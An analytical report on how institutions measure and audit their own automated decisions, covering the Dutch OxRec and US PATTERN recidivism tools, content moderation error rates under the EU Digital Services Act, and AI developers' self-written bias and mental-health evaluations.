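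Officers agreed with the tool in 78% of cases, but this is weak evidence that it worked, because they had seen its result first. Some officers told the inspectors that they could depart from the result and still had to give full reasons for their assessment. A university study found that the tool was not decisive, but that the OxRec score and a person's criminal record influenced the final assessment more than anything else.

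The service also ruled on a complaint about its own tool. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, argued that the question about a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. The service concluded that there was no discrimination but did not measure it. It defended the question by saying that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect is also a reason to drop the question, because the tool would lose little accuracy without it. The inspectors found that nobody had compared versions of the tool with and without the question.

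### The pause

The inspectors warned the service's directors in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, when the government sent the inspectors' findings to parliament. Officers now assess risk without it, for example by having a second officer check the result.

In the letter, the state secretary expressed regret and wrote that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. That is probably true of individual cases. But the service could still find out how well the scores predicted reoffending by matching the data it has collected since 2018 to later offences. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that the service could have used those data to refit the tool.

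The service did not pause three other tools, which it uses for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. The inspectors found no coding errors in them. Researchers had tested one of the three, Static-99R, on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002, but had not tested the other two, Stable-2007 and Acute-2007, in the Netherlands. The government thus kept two tools that, unlike the one it paused, had passed a check against their specifications, although nobody knows how well they predict reoffending in the Netherlands.

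The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register lists OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool) as "In development" and notes that the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The government wants to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, and has promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

### PATTERN and the officials who define it

The First Step Act of 2018, a US prison reform law, required the Department of Justice to assess every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending and to test its method every year. Researchers from the Bureau of Prisons and the National Institute of Justice, both parts of the department, built PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) using the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 (Hamilton et al., 2022, *Tailoring to a mandate*).

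The score affects how soon a prisoner can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend on approved programmes. They earn 5 more if they stay at minimum or low risk on two separate scores, one for general and one for violent reoffending.

The definitions appear in the fourth yearly review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). General recidivism is any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release. Drunk driving is the only traffic offence that counts. Violent recidivism is a new arrest for an offence in one of six categories, including robbery, assault and weapons offences, from a list kept by the bureau's own research office. The bureau also supplies the data for the review.

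Congress required four risk levels (minimum, low, medium and high), and the attorney general sets the cut-offs between them. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs for general recidivism, which reduced PATTERN's racial impact. A man now counts as medium risk from 40 points and as high risk from 55. Half of the men at medium risk had a new arrest or were back in prison within two years, and a 50% risk counts as high under OxRec.

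### What the yearly reviews found

The fourth review covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. The AUC at their last assessment before release was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on the score and the length of follow-up. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* had reported 0.75 to 0.79. The institute calls an AUC of 0.714 or higher "strong", but on the scale the Dutch inspectors used, 0.7 to 0.8 is "redelijk" (fair).

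When the attorney general moves a cut-off, the tool's error rates change, but its AUC stays the same because it depends only on how the tool ranks people. In the table, "flagged" means medium or high risk, and the follow-up is three years.

| Score | AUC | Flagged people who reoffended | Reoffenders not flagged | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.775 | 68% | 30% | 29% |
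| Men, violent | 0.770 | 32% | 22% | 38% |
| Women, general | 0.776 | 61% | 64% | 11% |
| Women, violent | 0.745 | 18% | 76% | 7% |

The general score for women has the highest AUC of the four, but it puts 64% of the women who reoffended at minimum or low risk. The violent score for men has almost the same AUC but errs in the other direction, since about two-thirds of the men it flagged had no new arrest for violence. Lower cut-offs for women would identify more reoffenders but also deny extra credit to more women who would not have reoffended. Setting the cut-offs therefore means weighing public safety against time in prison. Publishing only the AUC would hide this trade-off, but the institute also publishes the error rates.

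All the reviews of the current version found that Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to reoffend than white people with the same general score, so the tool overestimated their risk by comparison. The original version had the same problem. The true size of the gap is unknown because arrests are an imperfect measure of offending. In September 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on new convictions, which the institute thinks might reduce the difference. Nearly a year later, the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

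The first review, in January 2021, included an independent check of the data and code behind PATTERN. It found mistakes in how the developers had scored, coded and specified some of the items, about a year after the department published that version, whereas OxRec's errors lasted seven years. The bureau corrected the misprints in its PATTERN scoring forms, but recalculating the weights took longer. *Written Testimony* (2022), submitted to the US House of Representatives, notes that the rebuilt version was still not in use in January 2022. The department adopted it that April.

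### What the review committee could change

Some of that delay came from consulting an outside committee. Justice Roundtable (2019), writing for a group of advocacy organisations, says they worried about the lack of independent testing of risk tools while Congress was debating the Act. To meet such concerns, the Act required the National Institute of Justice to choose a nonpartisan non-profit with expertise in risk tools to appoint and host an Independent Review Committee. The agency chose the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in April 2019. Walters (2019), who was Hudson's chief operating officer and a member of the committee, describes Hudson's role in his testimony as selecting and hosting the experts.

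The Department of Justice announced that the committee would "assist" it. Members met officials in October 2019 to discuss their recommendations, and *The First Step Act of 2018* (Department of Justice, 2020) calls their input "critical". When the coding errors were found, the department put off changing the weights until it had consulted the committee and others on its plans and sought the attorney general's approval. The committee could therefore criticise a definition or a cut-off and slow a change, but it could not replace arrests with convictions or move a cut-off itself, because the attorney general made the decision.

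Two outside researchers, Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research organisation RTI International, carry out the reviews under contract to the National Institute of Justice. They have published findings that embarrass their client, including the racial differences. A Justice Department library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) as the "first external validation" of PATTERN. In statistics, "external" usually means that researchers tested a tool on people other than those used to build it, whether or not the researchers were independent of the agency that uses it.

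### Scores that nobody assigned

The people in the fourth review left prison before the bureau had begun assessing everyone with PATTERN, so the consultants calculated their scores afterwards from prison records. This has the advantage that the scores cannot have influenced when anyone got out or how officials treated them. But it means the review tested the consultants' calculations and not the scores that prisoners receive.

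The bureau's scoring already differs from PATTERN's design in at least one respect. The design does not count a prisoner waiting for a place on a high-school equivalency course as enrolled, but the bureau counts that prisoner as taking part. The National Institute of Justice mentions this difference in a footnote, and its effect may be small. But if the bureau's software had swapped two formulas, as the Dutch software did, a review based on recalculated scores would not detect the error. Reviewers would detect it by recalculating a random sample of the scores now in prisoners' files and comparing the results with what the bureau recorded.

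## Social media platforms: error rates, audits and outside appeals

Social media companies write rules about what people may post and remove posts that break them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the video platform TikTok both publish figures on how well they do this. The usual labels are "violating" and "not violating". A post can violate a platform's rules only because the platform wrote them, whereas people reoffend whether or not anyone scores their risk. The company also assigns the labels, first through the software and staff that remove posts and then through the reviewers who check a sample of the results.

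### Prevalence and the proactive rate

Meta describes prevalence as its most important measure. Prevalence is the percentage of content views that are of violating content, so 0.07% means 7 views in every 10,000. To measure it, Meta samples views and has reviewers label the posts. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people labelled each post in the sample, and a third settled disagreements. For rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence.

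Prevalence has a big advantage over ShotSpotter's accuracy rate because it includes violations that nobody complained about. But it counts views, so an abusive comment that only its target reads adds almost nothing. It also depends on how reviewers interpret the rules. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

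Meta also announced in that publication that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. The next one, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, showed that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models that found violations its older systems had missed. That may be right, but if a similar model now helps label the sample, a violation that both models miss will stay online and not be counted.

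The second common measure is the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as the percentage of the content or accounts Meta acted on that it found and dealt with before users reported them. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful comments. Software removes 97, the company removes 3 more after users report them, and 900 stay up. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is 10%. The proactive rate would also rise if users stopped reporting comments.

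When its proactive rate for hate speech was above 97%, Facebook (2021), now Meta, acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Companies still publicise such rates. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. TikTok's proactive rate for the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 was 99.1%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

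Neither figure measures how many violations stayed up. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta responded that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. Meta's 92% figure and the leaked estimate could both be correct.

### What seven experts told Facebook in 2019

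In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its published measures. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired the group of seven academics. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), so their pay did not depend on their conclusions.

Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that the experts received confidential documents and could question the engineers, but they saw no user data and did not audit the labelling. They could therefore judge the design of the measurements but not how well Facebook carried them out. According to Plumb's summary for Facebook, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the experts considered the published measures reasonable and compared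 prevalence to the way police forces measure crime. They also thought Facebook's method for auditing its reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described".

The first of their 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates. Davy recounts that they wanted precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted Facebook to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but warned that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

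Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules, which makes it hard to define an accurate label. That difficulty applies equally to prevalence, which Facebook was already publishing, because reviewers had to label ambiguous posts for that measure too. Facebook could have published precision along with the share of posts on which its reviewers disagreed.

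Facebook began publishing the number of appeals and restored posts that same month. It rejected a recommendation to compare its reviewers' judgments with users' understanding of the rules, saying that many users do not know the rules and that few of their reports lead to action. Those are good reasons not to let users decide individual cases, but weaker reasons not to find out how far the company's interpretation differs from theirs.

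### Meta's precision figure

Meta published precision for the first time in December 2025, more than six years after the experts asked for it. The announcement gave no figure for recall.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the content Meta acted on that was "truly violating". Reviewers label a sample of that content according to Meta's policies. Meta says two people "may" review a sample, a looser commitment than it made for prevalence in 2022. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

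By Meta's own standards, about one removal in ten is therefore a mistake. Meta opened the announcement by saying that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second is a share of all posts rather than of removals. There were hundreds of billions of posts, and Meta had no reason to remove most of them. If users produced 200 billion posts in the quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

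A single precision figure can also mislead because some kinds of removal are far more common than others. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose precision is 92% for 300 million spam removals and 55% for 8 million incitement removals. Overall precision would be 91%, even though nearly half of the incitement removals were mistakes. Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation, but its announcements give one figure for each platform.

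Still, this measure is better than most alternatives. Meta samples its removals whether or not anyone has objected to them, and the result makes the company look worse than a count of appeals could have.

### Accuracy worked out from appeals

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, requires platforms to report on their content moderation. The reports must include "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. Each platform chooses how to measure these.

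Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of content it removed automatically and later restored. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. In the report, Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator of error and acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

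The same document gives rates for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. They range from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 are higher than the overall rate of 4.1%. Meta does not explain why, but the overall rate covers "entities", which may include accounts as well as posts. If it does, the accounts would pull the average down, because Facebook automatically terminated 105 million accounts in the EU during those six months and restored fewer than a million terminated accounts after complaints. For an Italian user whose post is removed, the 23.1% rate is more informative than the overall rate.

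The overturn rate also rewards the wrong behaviour, because a company that looks for its own errors will have a higher rate than one that ignores them or makes appeals difficult. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook users appealed against 21,600 spam removals, but Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had removed as spam. It must have found nearly all of those mistakes without an appeal.

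In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts (not ads or items for sale) in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 posts in response. The restored posts equal about 3.3% of removals but 35% of complaints, so the measured error rate depends heavily on which total is used.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Removals that Facebook did not reverse after a complaint | 96.7% |
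| Complaints that did not lead to a restored post | 65% |
| Precision from Meta's own worldwide sample, third quarter of 2025 | just over 90% |

If one in ten of the EU removals was wrong, as in the worldwide sample, Facebook made about 2.4 million mistakes and corrected about a third of them after complaints. This estimate is rough, because the sample and the EU figures cover different places and periods, and some complaints concerned earlier removals. But it suggests that an accuracy rate based on appeals can leave out most errors.

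People are also much more likely to complain about some removals than others. Users complained about 23% of removals for bullying but less than 3% of those for breaking cybersecurity rules. The cybersecurity complaints succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. The few people who complained about cybersecurity removals may have had unusually good cases, so the 94% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of those removals were wrong overall.

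Appeals can still be a warning sign. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Successful appeals more than doubled, although the total number of appeals stayed level. Meta was probably removing more innocent posts than before, but the appeals cannot show how many.

TikTok's figures are harder to interpret. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 but does not define accuracy. TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in that period. In the second half of the year it removed 112 million, an increase partly due to including comments for the first time. Automated systems made 93.8% of these removals without prior human review, and 97.6% of the automated removals were "later confirmed as accurate", according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok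 EU users reach 178 million*.

What the 97.6% measures depends on how TikTok defines "confirmed". If its staff checked a random sample, the figure is an estimate of precision. If TikTok counted a removal as confirmed whenever no appeal succeeded, it is 100% minus the overturn rate. Either way, the remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million removals. The error rate appears to have tripled from 0.8%, but the change could come from comments, a new definition or worse moderation.

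Platforms now have to use a common reporting template, which makes it easier to compare how many posts they remove. Davy points out that the rules for the template do not define the measures. A reader therefore can't tell whether Meta's 4.1% is better or worse than TikTok's 2.4%. Davy traces the problem to 2020, when the Commission asked companies which measures they already published. The list in its questionnaire was very similar to the one that later became law.

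### What the auditors may question

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY checked whether Meta had effective controls over its reporting and had calculated the figures correctly, and concluded that Meta's account was fair "in all material respects". In its letter, published with the figures, EY wrote that Meta's management was responsible for defining the rules, labelling the content and choosing how to calculate each measure. EY expressly gave no opinion on the rules or the labelling.

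EY could therefore have caught missing data or an arithmetic error, but not reviewers labelling every doubtful post as harmless, which would lower the reported prevalence. Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter had the same limit because it accepted the company's definition of an error. EY did warn that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

The DSA requires companies to publish error rates but lets them define those rates. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit of every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These auditors have a broader task than EY had, because they must decide whether the company has complied with the law. The company selects and pays the auditor but may not influence the audit's methods or conclusions. The auditor can ask for internal data, access to algorithms and moderators'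 training material.

The auditor, however, starts from the platform's own benchmarks. The introduction to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, says that the audit criteria "should be based on" information from the platform about the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. It also says that the conclusion should be "positive with comments" when the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them.

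Suppose a platform decides that its automated moderation is accurate enough if it later restores less than 5% of what it removes. An auditor who finds a rate of 4.1% can comment that the overturn rate is a poor measure of accuracy and recommend random sampling, but the platform would still pass. The auditor can base such comments on Commission guidelines or court rulings, and the Commission can open its own investigation, so the platform's benchmark is not necessarily final. A practical reason for this arrangement is that the Act sets no minimum accuracy rate for an auditor to apply.

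KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the 2025 audits of 23 services. Auditors gave a positive opinion on 79% of individual obligations, a positive opinion with comments on 15% and a negative opinion on 6%. One negative finding can be enough to fail the whole audit, and 19 services received a negative opinion overall. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating both.

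Platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about their reports and how to challenge those decisions, with 43% of the audits negative on this point. KPMG lists 14 main findings, and none deals specifically with published error rates. Davy likewise found that the first audit reports contained little about how to measure whether moderation works. An auditor can therefore confirm that a platform has an appeals system and publishes an accuracy indicator without finding out how many of its removals were wrong.

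### Outside appeals

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body certified under the DSA. Appeals Centre Europe, one of several such bodies, handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and users can submit disputes for free. The centre asks the platform for the content, and its staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the decision.

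Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%).

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
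| Reported hate speech the platform left up (part of the row above) | 1,433 | 70% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In another 7,378 cases, most of them about suspended accounts, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not provide the content. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find it. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about accounts that Meta had suspended, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100.

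The centre sensibly excludes these default decisions from its 59%. Counting them as platform errors would raise the figure to 88%, and counting them as correct decisions would lower it to 17%. But excluding them lets a platform influence the figure by choosing which cases to send. It has less control when a post is still online, because the centre can view it through the link in the user's complaint.

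The centre's staff do not work for the platforms, so they assign the labels independently, but the platforms define what the labels mean. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude portrait in which both nipples were blurred. The centre found that the picture complied with Meta's nudity policy and recommended restoring it for adults, which Meta did. The centre did not have to consider whether a ban on visible nipples was a good rule. If a platform changed its policy to allow a particular insult, the centre would have to judge later disputes by the new policy, even if the people targeted still considered the insult hate speech.

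Platforms often ignore the centre's decisions. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions in hate speech cases brought by three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that they have carried out. The centre's label therefore seldom replaces the platform's, though a platform's refusal does not prove that its own label was right.

### Why 59% does not refute 99%

The 59% is not an error rate, because people do not dispute decisions at random. Most spammers know why the platform removed their posts and will not spend weeks on an appeal, but someone who lost a harmless holiday photo might. Appeals Centre Europe slightly encourages reading the figure as an error rate when it says that users "should not automatically assume that the platform has got it right".

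Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts with 99% accuracy, so 10,000 removals are wrong. One in every 100 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeals to an outside body, compared with only 7 in every 100,000 people whose posts were rightly removed. A second platform is only 90% accurate, and its users are less likely to appeal a wrong removal.

| | 99% accurate platform | 90% accurate platform |
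|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of wrong removals disputed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Successful disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Correct removals | 990,000 | 900,000 |
| Share of correct removals disputed | 0.007% | 0.0077% |
| Failed disputes | 69 | 69 |
| Success rate | 59% | 59% |

The appeals body would see exactly the same 169 disputes in both cases, although the second platform makes ten times as many mistakes. The relationship is simple if written as odds:

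successful disputes / failed disputes = (wrong removals / correct removals) × (dispute rate for wrong removals / dispute rate for correct removals)

The appeals body sees only the left-hand side. To work out the platform's accuracy, it would also need the last ratio, which is about 143 in the first case and 13 in the second. Nobody knows that ratio's real value, so a 59% success rate neither supports nor refutes a claim of 99% accuracy.

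The real 59% also combines mistaken removals with posts that the platform should have removed. An accuracy rate for removals concerns only mistaken removals, so the relevant figure is the 52% from nearly 600 cases. The 63% concerns posts that the platform missed or wrongly cleared, and there could be many of these even if every removal were correct.

Hate speech cases make up almost half of those reviewed, and the same three campaign groups submitted many of them. Across more than 1,000 of their disputes, the centre disagreed with the platforms 68% of the time. For digiQ, a Slovak group, the figure was 84%. Such groups have good reason to pick clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence of how platforms handle the average reported post. Their cases are still useful, because a platform that repeatedly leaves up Slovak posts that clearly break its rules probably moderates Slovak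 poorly, whatever its overall accuracy.

Disagreement also does not always prove a mistake. Disputed posts probably include many borderline ones, and two careful reviewers may interpret the same rule differently. The centre could test how much this matters by giving some of its cases to a second panel that does not know the first panel's decision. If the two panels often disagreed, some of the 59% would reflect vague rules.

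### What a random sample would add

An outsider could avoid the selection problem by sampling removals at random, before anyone has complained. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to tell the two invented platforms apart. The estimated accuracy would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure if that were 99%, and within about 2 points if it were 90%. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed almost three times as many cases but cannot make such an estimate, because it does not control which cases it receives.

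The reviewers should not know what the platform decided. Mixing the removed posts with similar posts that the platform left up is a simple way to arrange this. The sample should also be large enough to give separate results for each category and language. Otherwise, correct spam removals could hide a poor record on political speech, and a good average could hide a rate like Facebook's 24.7% for Maltese.

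Finding what a platform missed is much harder. In late 2021, Meta estimated that hate speech made up 0.02–0.03% of views on Facebook, so a random sample of 10,000 views would contain only two or three examples. A researcher who wanted 100 would have to label about 400,000 views. The researcher would need fewer labels if they sampled more heavily from posts that seem likely to break the rules and then adjusted for this in the calculation. But if they relied only on the platform's software to identify likely violations, the sample could miss the same posts that the software misses, so some of the sample should come from posts that the software classifies as harmless.

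Complaints that a platform has already rejected would be an easier place to start. In the first half of 2025, EU users filed 1.94 million complaints after Facebook turned down their reports about ordinary posts, and Facebook removed the post in about 10% of cases. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed posts that Facebook had left up, it disagreed with Facebook 55% of the time. The gap could mean that people take only their strongest cases to the centre, or that Facebook is too quick to reject complaints. Reviewing a random sample of the 1.75 million complaints that did not lead to a removal would help show which is right.

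All of this requires access to posts the public can no longer see. The yearly auditors can already request internal data, including the results of moderation decisions, so they could draw such a sample. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data, although Davy expects this process to take time to produce results.

Even a perfect random sample of posts labelled under Meta's rules would measure only how well Meta follows those rules. Reviewers could label the same posts again under a different standard, such as national law or ordinary users' understanding of the rules. A platform might then score 99% under its own standard and much less under the other.

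## Frontier AI developers that write their own tests and rubrics

Companies that build large AI models judge their models' answers by rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each defined good behaviour, written test questions, marked the replies and published the scores. Another AI model usually does the marking. AI companies also report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that many developers use. OpenAI has paid for one well-known benchmark and helped select the problems in another.

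### How a written answer becomes a percentage

A reply to "Should I stop taking my tablets?" can be good or bad in many ways, so the developer writes a rubric instead of the answer key it would use for a multiple-choice test. Experts or a model grader check each reply against the rubric, and the developer combines the results into one score.

Suppose the rubric for the tablets question has three criteria: the reply should ask which drug it is, warn against stopping suddenly, and suggest calling a pharmacist. Of 100 replies, 60 meet all three criteria, 30 meet two and 10 meet one. The developer could report a pass rate of 60% if a pass requires all three, 90% if two are enough, or an average score of 83%. If the rubric left out a criterion it should have had, such as asking why the user wants to stop, a reader could not tell from any of these figures.

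### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias five weeks apart in autumn 2025, when both had a commercial reason to look neutral. In July, President Trump had signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology.

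OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five ways in which a reply can be biased:

- it dismisses the user's political viewpoint;
- it amplifies the slant of the question;
- it presents political opinions as the model's own;
- it covers one side of an issue that has several legitimate sides, when the user did not ask for only one;
- it refuses to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

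To test its models for political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It also wrote reference answers to illustrate its Model Spec, the company's own account of how its models should behave. It used these answers to develop the rubric and then to check the grader, GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the four models tested. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of its earlier models, but it did not report how often people agreed with the grader or with one another.

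This procedure can show that the grader applies OpenAI's definition of bias, but not that the definition is good. Somebody has to decide which sides of an issue are "legitimate", and a refusal doesn't count as bias if the Model Spec justifies it. A user who thinks ChatGPT treats a settled question as open, or an open one as settled, may be objecting to the standard that the grader applies.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any signs of political bias. But that total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If one response in 100 concerns politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased, and if one in 1,000 does, up to 10% could be. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare, but it does not publish their share. Meta's claim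 to have wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content had the same weakness. OpenAI's estimate probably also depends on a cut-off for what counts as biased, because even its reference answers did not get a perfect score, but OpenAI does not disclose one.

The test covers American English and excludes replies that use web search, because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. But choosing sources is an easy way to slant an answer. OpenAI did publish some unflattering results: its models showed moderate bias on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal questions biased them more than strongly conservative ones did.

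### Anthropic's test and an outside one

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines a lack of bias as treating opposing political sides alike. In its test, a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

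A model that inflamed liberal and conservative users equally could do well on this test and badly on OpenAI's. The companies therefore measured different things, although both called them political bias.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
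| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic calls the top four models similar. It tested the Claude models with their system prompt, which told them to be even-handed. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model sees before a conversation starts. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and says system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with similar instructions, although Gemini came first without any.

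Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 46%, and Llama 4, which was last for even-handedness, came fourth with 31%. Anthropic could have come first in its own comparison by making this the main measure, but it chose even-handedness, on which two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models.

Under a third definition, users decide what counts as ground truth. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which people judged how popular AI models discussed contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. The study came out in May 2025, before GPT-5, so it does not contradict OpenAI's results for that model. Perceptions are also an imperfect standard, because people may see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike. Partisan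 dislike is a less likely explanation here, though, because supporters of both parties saw a slant in the same direction.

### Replies to people in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%.

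OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies. Clinicians reviewed its definitions, wrote ideal replies and rated replies from different models. Outsiders had a larger role than in the political test, but the definitions were still OpenAI's. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to measure its progress.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
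|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bad replies in real traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of good replies on hard test cases, August version → October version | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The 65–80% in the headline matches the estimates from real traffic. The clinicians found a fall of 39–52%, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the August version of GPT-5. Both sets of figures may be right, but a reader could easily assume that the 170 experts had measured the larger improvement.

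OpenAI reports how much the rate of bad replies in real traffic fell, but not the rate before or after the change. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 10% of them had received a bad reply before the update, a 65% fall would leave 5,250 people a week receiving one. If the starting rate was 1%, it would leave 525. OpenAI's estimates also depend on software that finds the relevant conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding more of them means accepting more false positives. Bad replies in conversations that the software misses are not counted.

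The largest improvements, in the last row of the table, come from tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Tests built this way exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test entirely from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, but the comparison between the two versions is still skewed. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, failures fell by less than half.

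It is also unclear what counts as a pass. The announcement describes the 92% as replies that complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour. The addendum reports 0.926 for what appears to be the same test, but there a pass means only that the reply contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A curt reply that ignored the user's distress might meet the addendum's standard but not the announcement's.

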